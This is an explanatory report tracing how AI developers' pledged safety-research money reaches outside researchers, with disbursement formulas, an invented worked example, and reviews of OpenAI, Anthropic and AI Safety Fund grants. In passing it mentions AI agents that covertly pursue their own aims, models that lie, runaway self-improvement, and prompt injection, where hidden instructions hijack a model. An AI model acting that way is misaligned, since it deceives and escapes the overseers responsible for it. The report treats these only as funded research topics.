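# How Much AI Developers' Safety Funding Reaches Outside Researchers

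## From a pledge to a researcher's account, and how to measure the passage

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These companies employ their own safety researchers, who work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through the systems' own behaviour or through people's misuse of them. Several developers also say that they fund safety research outside the company, and since 2023 they have announced grant programmes and joint funds for it, usually with a round sum in the headline. That sum is a pledge, and the amount a university or researcher eventually receives is usually smaller. Finding that amount requires tracing the money through several intermediaries.

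The membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, is the closest thing to a list of the developers. The Forum asks members to have a proven ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. In mid-2025 its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This list is only a starting point, because it did not include Elon Musk's xAI, which trains models of the same class.

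An outside researcher is a person or team who studies AI safety without working for a developer or taking its direction. University groups, non-profit institutes and people working alone can all qualify. The AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists finance together, invited all of these and "for-profit mission-driven entities" to apply in its *RFP* (2024), a call for proposals on AI and biological weapons. The fund added that views critical of the funders would not disqualify a proposal. A researcher can therefore accept a developer's grant and still count as outside, but one who takes the developer's instructions, such as a contractor who tests a model to its specification, counts as inside.

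One reason for a company with its own safety staff to fund outside researchers is independent checking, since a developer that grades its own model has an interest in the grade. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists "independent, standardized evaluations" of frontier models as an aim of the funding. Another reason is to widen the range of research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a grant for work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, argues that a lab has no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. OpenAI wanted outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that may fit no single organisation's roadmap, partly as insurance in case today's dominant methods stop working. These are the reasons a company gave in a press announcement, and good publicity is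 presumably another. The insurance argument seems sound whatever the motive, because teams that share one employer and one plan will tend to miss the same things.

Independent researchers need money for computing and salaries, and the freedom to publish results the funder dislikes. OpenAI concedes that they often find it hard to do work that depends on frontier models and heavy computing.

### What can go wrong between the promise and the research

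The passage starts with a commitment, which here means a public promise of a sum, with or without a date. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official statistics on foreign aid, uses the word more strictly. Its *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* defines a commitment as "a firm obligation, expressed in writing and backed by the necessary funds". Few company announcements would clearly meet that definition. They are closer to what Candid, a US organisation that collects data on philanthropy, calls a pledge. Clerkin (2025), in *3 pitfalls to avoid when analyzing the dollars going to your cause*, explains that no contract obliges a funder to fulfil a pledge, and that Candid never reclassifies one because it is "virtually impossible to tell" whether the funder fulfilled it. Pledges are broad (her example is "$5 million to support education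 over the next decade") and grants are narrow, so nobody can reliably match grants to pledges.

A commitment can therefore pay out less than announced without anyone breaking a contract. It can be conditional, like the shares that Anthropic set aside for public benefit in October 2026, which were subject to its stockholders' approval. The headline figure can also be a maximum. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) opens with a commitment of $5 million but later describes grants "totaling up to $5 million". If too few good proposals arrive, the company can spend less without breaking its commitment.

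In many cases, the developer then pays an intermediary, which passes the money on, rather than paying researchers directly. AI funds are young and small, so the gap between promise and payment is easier to see in climate finance, where trackers publish separate figures for each stage. *Climate Finance Thematic Briefing* (Watson, Schalatek and Evéquoz, 2026) reports pledges of $29.96bn to the Green Climate Fund, the largest of the funds it lists, and deposits of $23.78bn for the period up to 2025. About a fifth of the promised money had not reached the fund, though some of it may not have been due yet.

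Even a deposit may not be cash. The World Bank reported $16.5bn held in trust for the same fund at the end of September 2025, including $4.7bn in promissory notes, which are written promises to pay later. The fund had also approved $13.5bn for projects but not yet transferred it. Intermediaries also have running costs, and they can close. The Meridian Institute, the first administrator of the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the money since, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

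An award is a decision to give a stated sum to a named recipient, but it often isn't final. For its 2023–24 safety grants, OpenAI said applicants would receive preliminary approval, confirm details, go through a last round of diligence and formal approval, and then sign a grant agreement. The company aimed to finish all this and transfer the money within a month, but it expected to negotiate different terms with universities, and such negotiations can stall. Recipients abroad may face one more check. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that also funds AI safety research, requires every foreign institution it pays directly to show that it is the equivalent of a US public charity (*The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda*, 2026). If an institution has no determination of this status, Schmidt Sciences orders one from an outside service and pays the fee, but the process still takes time.

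Disbursement is the payment of a grant to a research institution or a researcher. Funders often pay in instalments. OpenAI reserved the option of paying some multi-year grants annually after a light review of progress, so a three-year award could be only one-third disbursed during its first year even if the project is on track. A project may never receive the remaining instalments if it fails its review or its lead researcher changes jobs.

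Then the university takes its overhead, which research administrators call indirect cost. It covers shared expenses such as buildings, libraries, payroll and purchasing. The university adds it as a percentage of direct costs, which are the project's own salaries, equipment and supplies. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026) gives figures for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for health research. Most of the 354 institutions in a 2025 economics study had negotiated rates between 50% and 70%, with an average of 58%, but the effective rate averaged 42%. Much of the gap presumably arises because universities normally charge the rate on a base that excludes equipment, tuition, fellowships and the part of each subcontract above $50,000.

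An overhead rate stated as a percentage of direct costs is always higher than overhead's share of the whole grant. A 50% rate, for example, amounts to a third of the grant. NIH spent $9.5bn of the $34bn it awarded in fiscal 2025 on indirect costs, or 28%. The Congressional Research Service gives an effective rate of 42%, which it describes as the portion of a grant that covers overhead. The two figures are roughly consistent if the 42% is a share of direct costs, because $9.5bn is 39% of the remaining $24.5bn.

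Private funders mostly refuse to pay overhead at that level. OpenAI limited universities to 10% of direct costs in its 2023–24 grants, and Schmidt Sciences asks for 10% or less in its 2026 call for AI safety proposals. For its grants on teenagers, OpenAI set the cap at 10% of the whole grant, which is slightly more generous because 10% of direct costs is only about 9% of the total. Sometimes funders bypass the university. OpenAI offered graduate students a $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research, and hoped to pay the computing money directly to the student.

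A low cap on indirect costs does not necessarily mean that more research gets done per dollar. The university still has to pay for overhead such as heating, either with money from elsewhere or by charging it to the project as a direct cost. The Congressional Research Service reports that university associations raise a similar objection. They say foundations and federal agencies classify direct and indirect costs differently, so their rates are a poor comparison.

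### The formulas

Three ratios and a delay describe most of this.

disbursement rate = money disbursed by date *t* ÷ money committed by date *t*

pass-through rate = money an intermediary has paid on to researchers by date *t* ÷ money it has received by date *t*

outside share = safety money that goes to outside researchers in a period ÷ the developer's total safety spending in that period

The disbursement rate measures how much of its pledge a developer has paid, and the pass-through rate measures the share of its funding that an intermediary passes on. A fund can pass on every dollar it gets even if the developer behind it has paid in only half of what it announced. The outside share is how much of its safety effort a company entrusts to people it doesn't control, and it can be tiny even when the other two rates are 100 percent.

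The time lag is the interval from the pledge to the payment. Since payments come in pieces, the natural summary is an average in which each payment counts in proportion to its size:

average lag = sum of (each payment × months since the pledge) ÷ sum of all payments

This average makes slow payers look better than they are, because money that has not arrived has no payment date and is left out of the sum. A developer that pays one dollar promptly and withholds the rest therefore scores well. A safer figure to report alongside it is the time until half of the pledge has reached researchers, which stays blank until that happens.

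### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a developer pledges $10m for outside safety research and pays $8m into a pooled fund. The fund awards $7m to university teams. Three years after the pledge, it has paid them $5m. The universities charge overhead at 50% of direct costs.

| Stage (invented figures) | Amount | Share of the stage before | Share of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed by the developer | $10m | – | 100% |
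| Paid into the fund | $8m | 80% | 80% |
| Awarded to universities | $7m | 87.5% | 70% |
| Disbursed to universities | $5m | 71.4% | 50% |
| Direct costs of research | $3.3m | 66.7% | 33% |

The disbursement rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. The pass-through rate is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. In the last row, overhead adds half of the direct costs, *d*, so 1.5 × *d* = $5m and *d* is about $3.3m. Taking 50% off the $5m would wrongly give $2.5m. If the funder had capped overhead at 10% of direct costs, the $5m would have left about $4.5m for direct costs.

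Multiplying the shares in the third column (80% × 87.5% × 71.4%) gives the 50%, and the separate shares show where the other half is. The developer still owes $2m. The fund has awarded another $2m that it hasn't paid, and the last $1m has either been spent on the fund's costs or is waiting for a good proposal. Readers need the payment schedule as well as the ratio to tell whether money is late or never coming.

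Now suppose that the $5m arrived as $2m after 18 months and $3m after 30. The average lag for that money is (2 × 18 + 3 × 30) ÷ 5, or about 25 months. The other $5m of the pledge has still not arrived after 36 months. Counting it at 36 raises the average for the whole pledge to at least 30.6 months. Half of the pledge had reached the universities by month 30.

If the developer spent $200m on safety over the three years, including what it gave away (another invented figure), its outside share is 4% counting the $8m that left the company, or 2.5% counting only the $5m that researchers received. Both are defensible, but the second fits the definition better because money still in a fund's account has not yet gone to any researcher.

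### Why a rate needs a date and a boundary

A disbursement rate of zero means much more five years after a pledge than one month after, yet figures are still cited without dates. Dates also matter because funds of this kind move slowly. The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* came in December 2025.

The boundary, meaning what counts in the numerator and the denominator, matters about as much. CIF (2025), the secretariat of the Climate Investment Funds, which pay for projects through development banks, reported a disbursement ratio of 72.3% for project implementation in June 2024, up from 65.3% a year earlier. Its denominator is the money the banks' boards had approved, so it excludes pledges. Dividing the same payments by the somewhat larger sum that the funds' own committees had approved by that date gives 68.1%.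 Some of the year's improvement also came from cancellations. Across the whole portfolio, the funds cancelled $276m of earlier approvals and approved only $241.4m of new money, so the total shrank while payments grew. With the cancelled sums added back, the ratio would be about 70%. Most of the rise therefore came from higher payments, but a funder can also raise this kind of ratio by cancelling projects, and a reader would be unlikely to interpret an improvement that way.

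Even "disbursed" has more than one definition. CIF uses it for money that a development bank has transferred to a country or a private body carrying out the project. Climate Funds Update, which tracks climate money through four stages (pledged, deposited, approved, disbursed), has a handbook called *Notes and Methodology* that counts money as disbursed only when there is proof it has been spent, including on administration. The handbook also uses "committed funds" as another name for deposits, so money described as committed may already have been paid in. It warns that a low disbursed figure may reflect either slow payment or missing information. The same problem affects AI safety grants. When there is no public record of a payment, the amount should be entered as "unknown", because entering zero would imply without evidence that the funder had paid nothing.

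A usable statement of a rate would read something like "By 30 June 2026, researchers had received 50% of the cash that company X committed to safety research in 2023, counting payments to universities before overhead and leaving out computing credits." The wording is clumsy, but changing any clause could change the percentage.

### Recurrent counting errors

The most common way to overstate this funding is probably to count one gift twice, once when the giver announces it and again when the fund does. OpenAI gave $7.5m for alignment research, which it converted to about £5.6m, to the Alignment Project, a fund that the British government's AI Security Institute set up. The Institute announced a total of £27m for the fund, with OpenAI among the backers. Adding the two announced figures gives nearly £33m, which counts OpenAI's £5.6m twice. The Institute also mentioned £12m of new money that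 was already part of the £27m, so adding that too would overstate the total further.

Clerkin says Candid's researchers avoid this double counting by flagging and filtering out every grant whose recipient also appears in the data as a grantmaker. This is sensible but blunt, since it would exclude research money given to an institute that does its own research but also makes small grants. Counting both a pledge and the later grants that fulfil it causes the same problem, so her team analyses pledges separately or leaves them out. Candid's *Share your grants data* asks funders to mark each amount as paid or authorised. AI developers' announcements would be much less confusing if they followed this small requirement.

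Multi-year commitments also can't be compared directly with a single year's payments. Aid statisticians record the whole commitment in the year it is signed and record payments in the years they are made, as the OECD's *Commitments' interpretation and reporting practice of selected DAC members* (2022) points out. Company pledges can be misread in the same way. To use invented figures again, a pledge of $10m over five years may look like a quarter of a $40m annual safety budget, but it averages $2m a year, or 5%. The same paper found that governments disagree on what counts as a commitment. Some mean political pledges, Australia mostly means its planned payments, and Norway records the full amount when it signs an agreement. Norway's statisticians concluded that anyone measuring a donor's actual effort should use disbursements, because payments leave less room for interpretation.

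Some support comes as credits, which let a researcher use a company's models or computers without paying. Credits are in-kind support, meaning help in a form other than cash, and companies often call them grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, the company's own service. These may be just what a team needs if it wants to run experiments on Tinker. But they can't pay a salary, and their face value is a list price that the seller sets, so credits belong in a separate column from cash.

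The last error is to count funding as safety research because the word "safety" appears in a headline. In February 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported a gift to Public First, an advocacy group that backs congressional candidates. The money may well matter for safety, but it pays for politics rather than research. OpenAI's grants on teenagers appeared under the heading "Safety" on its website. Some of the projects may test safeguards, but the programme as a whole is more accurately described as research on adolescents' social and emotional development. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes free credits for work in biology, physics, climate science and other fields. These should not be counted as safety funding, since they are neither cash nor for safety research.

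### Whose money it is

A sum with the right date and label can still be credited to the wrong giver. "OpenAI" may mean the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, or the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI states that the company funds and runs the grants on teenagers, but in many announcements the giver is unclear. This affects whether a grant can be checked, because a US foundation must report its grants on a public tax return and a company doesn't have to. In Candid's data on funders with at least one published transaction between 2019 and 2023, Clerkin counts 86,925 independent foundations and 514 companies that give directly. Far more foundations than companies give at all, but she also notes that information on funders who don't have to report to the tax authority is limited to what they choose to publish.

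Joint funding also makes it harder to tell how much a developer gave. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* launched a $10m programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, so crediting all $10m to OpenAI overstates its contribution by whatever Schmidt gave. When funders pool their money, nobody can say exactly whose money paid for which project. The usual solution is to divide each payment among the funders in proportion to their contributions. By that convention, OpenAI's £5.6m makes it the source of about a fifth of each Alignment Project grant.

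Anthropic's new fund is harder to classify. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so the shares remain Anthropic's in economic terms until the fund pays somebody. Moving them into the fund is therefore a commitment, not yet an award or disbursement. It is also unclear whether the commitment is to safety research, because Anthropic writes that it keeps its AI safety work inside the company and gives AI's effect on jobs as its example for the fund.

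Founders and employees are another source of funding. NDTV, citing an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that the company's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth and that staff have pledged company shares worth billions, which the company matches. The founders and employees are giving personal money, which can go to any cause they choose. The match is company money, so any of it that goes to safety research counts as the developer's funding. Such pledges may not be kept. Fortune (2026) recalled the criticism that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a campaign in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, have yet to follow through.

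A founder's private gift can't fulfil a company's pledge, so counting it in the disbursement rate overstates how much the company has paid. But a measure of how far outside researchers depend on the fortunes of the AI industry should include founders' gifts along with the company's grants and its fund, since all three draw on the value of the same business.

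## What companies announce about the grants they give directly

In a direct grant programme, an AI developer invites proposals, chooses some and pays for them itself, without going through a pooled fund or foundation. This leaves fewer stages at which money can be held up, but few people besides the company and the recipient have any record of the grants, so outsiders depend largely on what the company posts on its website. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes of this kind. The comparison below covers only these two companies and omits OpenAI's grants for democratic input to AI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI may well have similar programmes, so their absence here doesn't mean they give nothing.

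### OpenAI's grants

The Superalignment Fast Grants of December 2023 fit the definition of safety research better than the other OpenAI programmes compared here. OpenAI used "superalignment" to mean keeping AI systems safe once they are much more capable than people. At the time, developers trained models on people's judgements of the models' answers. OpenAI argued that this method may fail when people can no longer evaluate the output, such as a million lines of complicated code. The grants were for research on alternatives, such as using AI systems to help people check other AI systems, or examining a model's internal workings to detect lies.

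OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2m to academic labs, non-profits and individuals, including people who had never worked on alignment, and promised an answer within four weeks of the closing date. At that size, $10m would fund between five and 100 grants. The announcement opened the competition, so it came out before any winners were chosen. It is good evidence that OpenAI and Eric Schmidt promised the money in December 2023, but not of what they later paid.

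OpenAI also didn't disclose how much of the money was Schmidt's. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote without citing a source that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of Schmidt's. If that is right, OpenAI itself committed at most $5m.

The cybersecurity grants are older and smaller, and OpenAI has published more about their results. In 2023 OpenAI set aside $1m for defensive uses of AI, to be given in increments of $10,000 as "API credits, direct funding and/or equivalents". The API lets other software use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program Terms* forbid recipients to sell the credits or exchange them for cash. After about a year, the company had received more than 600 applications. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* highlighted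 "a few" of the projects, including one at David Wagner's lab at the University of California, Berkeley. By March 2025 OpenAI had received over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

If each of the 28 projects received at least $10,000, OpenAI gave out at least $280,000 in some form. All of it could have been credits, so the lower limit for cash is zero. Only some of the work is AI safety research as defined here. OpenAI mentions projects on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and these count because prompt injection is a way of misusing AI systems. Using a model to write more secure software is ordinary computer security. The programme may since have moved further from research. *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, an entry in Grantable's directory of grants, carries a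 notice from February 2026 that OpenAI was turning the programme towards large-scale deployment of its models.

In December 2025 OpenAI invited proposals on AI and mental health. The Associated Press noted in *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* that the company was then facing lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or caused harmful delusions. OpenAI (2025) offered between $5,000 and $100,000 per project, "totaling up to $2 million", to adults with a research affiliation or significant experience of mental health, and gave for-profit organisations low priority. Spending the full $2m would take between 20 and 400 grants. The Associated Press reported that the company "would award $2 million", although OpenAI had given that figure as a maximum.

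The call was open for less than three weeks, and OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 15 January 2026. In an update added to *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) on 28 January, OpenAI reported that it had received more than 1,000 entries and had notified everyone whose proposal it was funding. It did not name the recipients or give the number of grants or the total awarded. The update implies that OpenAI made some awards, for a total between $5,000 and $2m if it kept to its own limits.

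How much of this is safety research depends on the project. OpenAI suggested testing whether a model's safeguards still work when a distressed person writes in slang, which is clearly safety research. It also suggested studying how therapists use AI tools, much of which would be health services research. The mental-health grants covered reasonable indirect costs under each institution's own policies, while the teen grants capped overhead at 10%.

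A smaller programme for Europe, the Middle East and Africa followed in January 2026. OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) offered €500,000 in total, mostly in awards of €25,000 to €100,000, to non-governmental organisations and research bodies. Literacy courses and child-protection work were eligible alongside research, so even a full account of the money would not show how much of it funded research. OpenAI had selected finalists by April but did not name them in its update.

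At least one recipient became public by another route. Фокус's *OpenAI допоможе вивчити вплив ШІ на українську освіту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Ukraine's digital ministry announced that a Ukrainian project had won ahead of 12 rivals. The team plans to survey 7,000 pupils, parents and teachers about AI in wartime schools. The report gives the size of the whole programme but no figure for this award. Searching recipients' own announcements can therefore fill in names that a company leaves out, though it will favour recipients that like publicity, as ministries usually do.

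OpenAI was more open about its policy grants. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in August, named the 14 organisations chosen from more than 400 applicants and described each project. The company promised the group $1m in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1m in API credits, but it did not state what any one organisation would get. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) covered Yonsei's selection in some detail but also reported only the totals.

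Most of the policy projects concern taxes, benefits, energy or public services, but three deal fairly directly with safety. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out how to recognise and respond to AI systems whose self-improvement gets out of control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will study how countries can legally share information about AI and biological risks, and the Council on Strategic Risks will examine how national-security staff can learn to oversee frontier AI. If each received the average grant, the three would get about $214,000 in total, but this is a guess because OpenAI may not split the money evenly.

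OpenAI may spend up to $5m on grants for research on teenagers, with awards of up to $1m each. It took applications from 8 September to 6 October 2026 and promised decisions by 13 November. Every grantee must send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027 and a final report. OpenAI encourages publication but does not require it, so a team could share its results only with the company. Reviewers score proposals on whether they can produce trustworthy findings that may be unfavourable to AI companies, but also on how well they complement OpenAI's internal research. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical blog post, objects to the timing because OpenAI began rolling out a version of ChatGPT for teenagers three weeks before it asked for the research. The objection has some force, although teenagers were using chatbots before then and late evidence is still useful.

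The terms of OpenAI's next commitment protect publication better. In November 2026 the company promised $2m to a research network under the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the research teams keep control of their conclusions, and negative or inconclusive findings will also be published. The money is for tools that measure AI's risks and benefits for children. This is a borderline case of direct giving, because the money reaches the teams through a network that will presumably have a say in dividing it. OpenAI did not give a timetable, name the teams or say how the $2m would be divided, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* noted two days later.

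### Anthropic's economic research money

Anthropic's Economic Futures programme, which funds economics research, has grown faster than any of these. When it began in June 2025, Anthropic offered research awards of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits, for empirical studies of AI's effects on work and productivity. Academic economists, data scientists and doctoral students could apply, and Anthropic asked them to share their findings within six months of receiving the grant. The programme's page gives these terms and shows that applications are closed, but it doesn't list recipients.

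That autumn the company committed $10m to expand the programme, but part of the money was for conferences rather than research, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announced $200m for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which it called "an evolution" of the earlier programme. It is unclear whether the new sum includes what remained of the old one, so adding them to get $210m could count some dollars twice. The same announcement included $150m for a fellowship programme, so quoting its combined figure of $350m as research funding would overstate the amount by 75%.

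WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that "scant details" were available. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) gave more. The fund will mostly support projects of $5m to $30m, or about seven to 40 projects if it spends everything in that range. Its minimum direct grant is $1m, 20 times the largest award under the old scheme. Universities, research institutes and experienced non-profits can apply, but individuals can't apply in their own right. Anthropic said it expects to have the most impact through large projects and had found many small grants hard to manage at once.

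The change makes some of the money easier to trace and some harder. A $10m field experiment on unemployment insurance would be hard to hide, and a large institution is likely to announce it. But Anthropic is also looking for partners to run programmes of small pilots, and each partner would be an intermediary with its own costs and disclosure practices.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, the fund's page, listed research priorities but no grantees. The agenda had appeared only four months earlier, and experiments on this scale take time to negotiate, so the lack of grantees isn't suspicious yet. However, the agenda gave no date by which Anthropic would spend the $200m, so outsiders can't tell whether the payments are late.

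### The announcements side by side

A "no" in the last column means the company did not confirm payment in its announcement or a later update, though the recipients may still have been paid.

| Programme | Sum promised | Cash? | Safety research? | Recipients named? | Payment confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity (2023) | $1m | Cash, credits or equivalents | Partly | A few | 28 projects "funded", no sums |
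| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants (December 2023) | $10m, with Eric Schmidt | Yes | Yes | Not at launch | Not at launch |
| OpenAI, mental health (December 2025) | Up to $2m | Yes | Partly | Not in the January 2026 update | No |
| OpenAI, youth in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (January 2026) | €500,000 | Yes | Partly, with literacy and youth work | Not in the April 2026 update; one by Ukraine's digital ministry | No |
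| OpenAI, policy ideas (August 2026) | $1m, plus up to $1m in credits | About half | 3 of 14 projects | All 14, without individual sums | No |
| OpenAI, teenagers (September 2026) | Up to $5m | Yes | Mostly adolescent development | Not at launch | Not at launch |
| OpenAI, children (November 2026) | $2m | Apparently | Partly | Network only, no teams | No |
| Anthropic, Economic Futures awards (from June 2025) | $10m for the whole programme | Cash and credits | No, economics | Not on the programme's page | No |
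| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Fund (June 2026) | $200m | Yes | No, economics | None by late November 2026 | No |

The promised grants total about $221m plus €500,000, excluding credits and Anthropic's earlier $10m. The Fast Grants, the only programme devoted entirely to technical safety research, account for less than 5% of that, and some of their $10m came from Schmidt. Counting every OpenAI programme in the table as safety research would raise the safety share to only about a tenth. These figures cover only direct grants, so they exclude money given through pooled funds, such as the $7.5m OpenAI gave to the British government's Alignment Project.

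### How far an announcement can take a reader

A launch announcement shows who made a promise, when, and for what purpose. It also records the terms, so a company that later changes them can't easily deny it. For example, anyone can compare Anthropic's maximum award in 2025 with its minimum in 2026. The announcement gives at most an upper limit on the amount that reached researchers, and only if the company did not enlarge the programme afterwards.

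An update after the closing date is stronger evidence that a company awarded grants. OpenAI's message about the mental-health grants shows that it had selected recipients, since falsely claiming to have notified them would be a pointless risk. A list of names is stronger still, because a journalist can check with a named recipient such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Even a list is evidence only that grants were awarded, not that they were paid. OpenAI wrote in August that it "will provide" the money for the policy projects, and it had warned applicants for the teen grants that they might have to sign an agreement before receiving any money.

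The word "funded" in the cybersecurity update comes closest to confirming payment, but it is the funder's own description, with no amount stated, and it covers credits as well as money. The disbursement rate is therefore unknown for every programme in the table. Most funders don't announce each payment, so the rate may still be close to 100% for the older programmes.

Independent confirmation would have to come from the recipients' accounts, the acknowledgements in their papers, or tax returns. Tax returns are unlikely to help with the mental-health and teen grants, because OpenAI's operating company pays for them, not the OpenAI Foundation.

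### Why a company might publish so little

OpenAI did not explain in its January update why it left out the names and the total. One legitimate reason might be privacy. The call invited people with experience of mental health as well as established academics, and some of them may not want their names on a company's website. A researcher who studies suicide might also expect hostile messages after taking OpenAI's money. Privacy is a fair reason to withhold the name of anyone who asks, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of grants or their total value, which would identify nobody.

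The small size of the grants is a weaker excuse for not naming the recipients. Listing hundreds of $5,000 awards would be tedious, and Anthropic's remark about managing many small grants suggests that the administrative burden is real. But OpenAI named all 14 recipients of its policy grants, which on average were worth about as much in cash as its mental-health awards. It also had enough staff to review more than 1,000 mental-health proposals, which is much more work than listing the winners.

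Unfinished paperwork is the most convincing explanation for a company's early silence about its grants. An award can fall through during contract talks, and announcing it too early embarrasses both sides. OpenAI's programme for Europe, the Middle East and Africa required approval from its legal and communications staff before each award. It is unclear what the communications staff were approving. It may have been only the wording of a press release, but applicants who planned to study OpenAI's own safeguards had reason to ask. Unfinished paperwork could explain silence about the mental-health grants in January 2026, two weeks after the deadline for decisions, but it would explain much less a year later, when most of the agreements should have been signed or abandoned.

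Companies may overlook that researchers also have an interest in disclosure. Readers of a study on ChatGPT and depression will want to know whether OpenAI paid for it, and a public list lets them check even if the study doesn't mention it. OpenAI could meet most of the objections by publishing the number of grants, the total paid and the date, and by naming institutions unless a recipient had asked it not to.

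## Pooled funds whose grants can be traced

In a pooled fund, several funders share one administrator. A developer's money passes through this administrator before it reaches researchers, but the administrator also publishes its own records. Two such funds take developers' money for safety research and have named the groups they support. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, manages the AI Safety Fund, and the British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project.

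### The AI Safety Fund's first round

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the Forum's four founding members, announced the AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023 in a joint statement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The companies committed over $10m together with four philanthropic backers: the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The money was mainly for new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The companies called the fund an important part of keeping a promise they had made at the White House that year, to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems.

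Some of the headline $10m was uncertain because, according to a footnote, the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not formally committed any money. The companies didn't say how much each would give. They described the sum as initial funding and expected more from other partners, but in August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still put the fund at "$10 million+" and named essentially the same supporters.

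The companies chose the Meridian Institute, a US non-profit consultancy, to administer the fund. An affiliated charity, Meridian Prime, did the work, according to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). The Forum seems to have stayed out of the payments at first. It is a business association that files a Form 990, the public annual return of US tax-exempt organisations. Siviq, a website that republishes data from these returns, shows that the Forum collected $2m in membership dues between July 2023 and June 2024 and paid no grants. The fund's first grants are missing from the Forum's return presumably because the money was in Meridian Prime's accounts.

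In April 2024, about six months after the launch, the Frontier Model Forum announced that the fund was awarding its first grants. Researchers could not apply for them, because the fund had approached the recipients itself. Inviting people is quicker than running a competition, but outsiders cannot see who else was considered. The Forum did not disclose the number of grants or their total value, but said the fund would name the recipients on its own website in July. The Forum's list of fund news has no entry between April and November 2024, when the fund published an update on its grantmaking. If the fund first named the recipients in that update, it did so four months late.

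This round probably funded at least two sets of test questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) describes both, which researchers had completed earlier that year with the fund's support. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments, and Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The second round had only stopped taking proposals in January 2025, so the money more likely came from the first.

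The June update also covers a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out biological procedures. The Forum was funding this study jointly with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, and did not describe its part as AI Safety Fund money, so the study doesn't belong in the fund's total. A reader could easily count it by mistake, because the update gives the fund's email address for questions.

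### An open competition and a change of administrator

In its second round, the AI Safety Fund accepted proposals from anyone eligible. Its cybersecurity call ran from 18 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The fund planned eight to ten grants of $350,000 to $600,000 across biosecurity and cybersecurity, or $2.8m to $6m in total. On 16 December it opened another call, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and ways to authenticate synthetic media, with grants capped at $500,000 each and a deadline of 31 January. Both calls required researchers to finish within a year and to study models that developers had already released.

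The administrator ran into a financial crisis before the Forum announced any winners. Meridian Institute (2025) gave notice on 12 May that it would lay off most of its staff and wind down by the end of September, though the Forum dates this announcement to June. Meridian attributed the crisis to having less work lined up and to the funding climate for US non-profits, so the AI Safety Fund doesn't appear to have caused it. The Forum then took over the fund. Neither organisation said in its notice how much money was left at the handover.

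On 11 December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named 11 recipients, which the fund had selected from over 100 proposals. Four are universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. Among the others, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that covertly pursue their own aims, and Faculty AI is automating attacks on models to expose biological risks. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights are repeat recipients. Judging by their titles, about seven projects concern biology or cybersecurity, slightly fewer than the fund had planned, and none concerns synthetic media.

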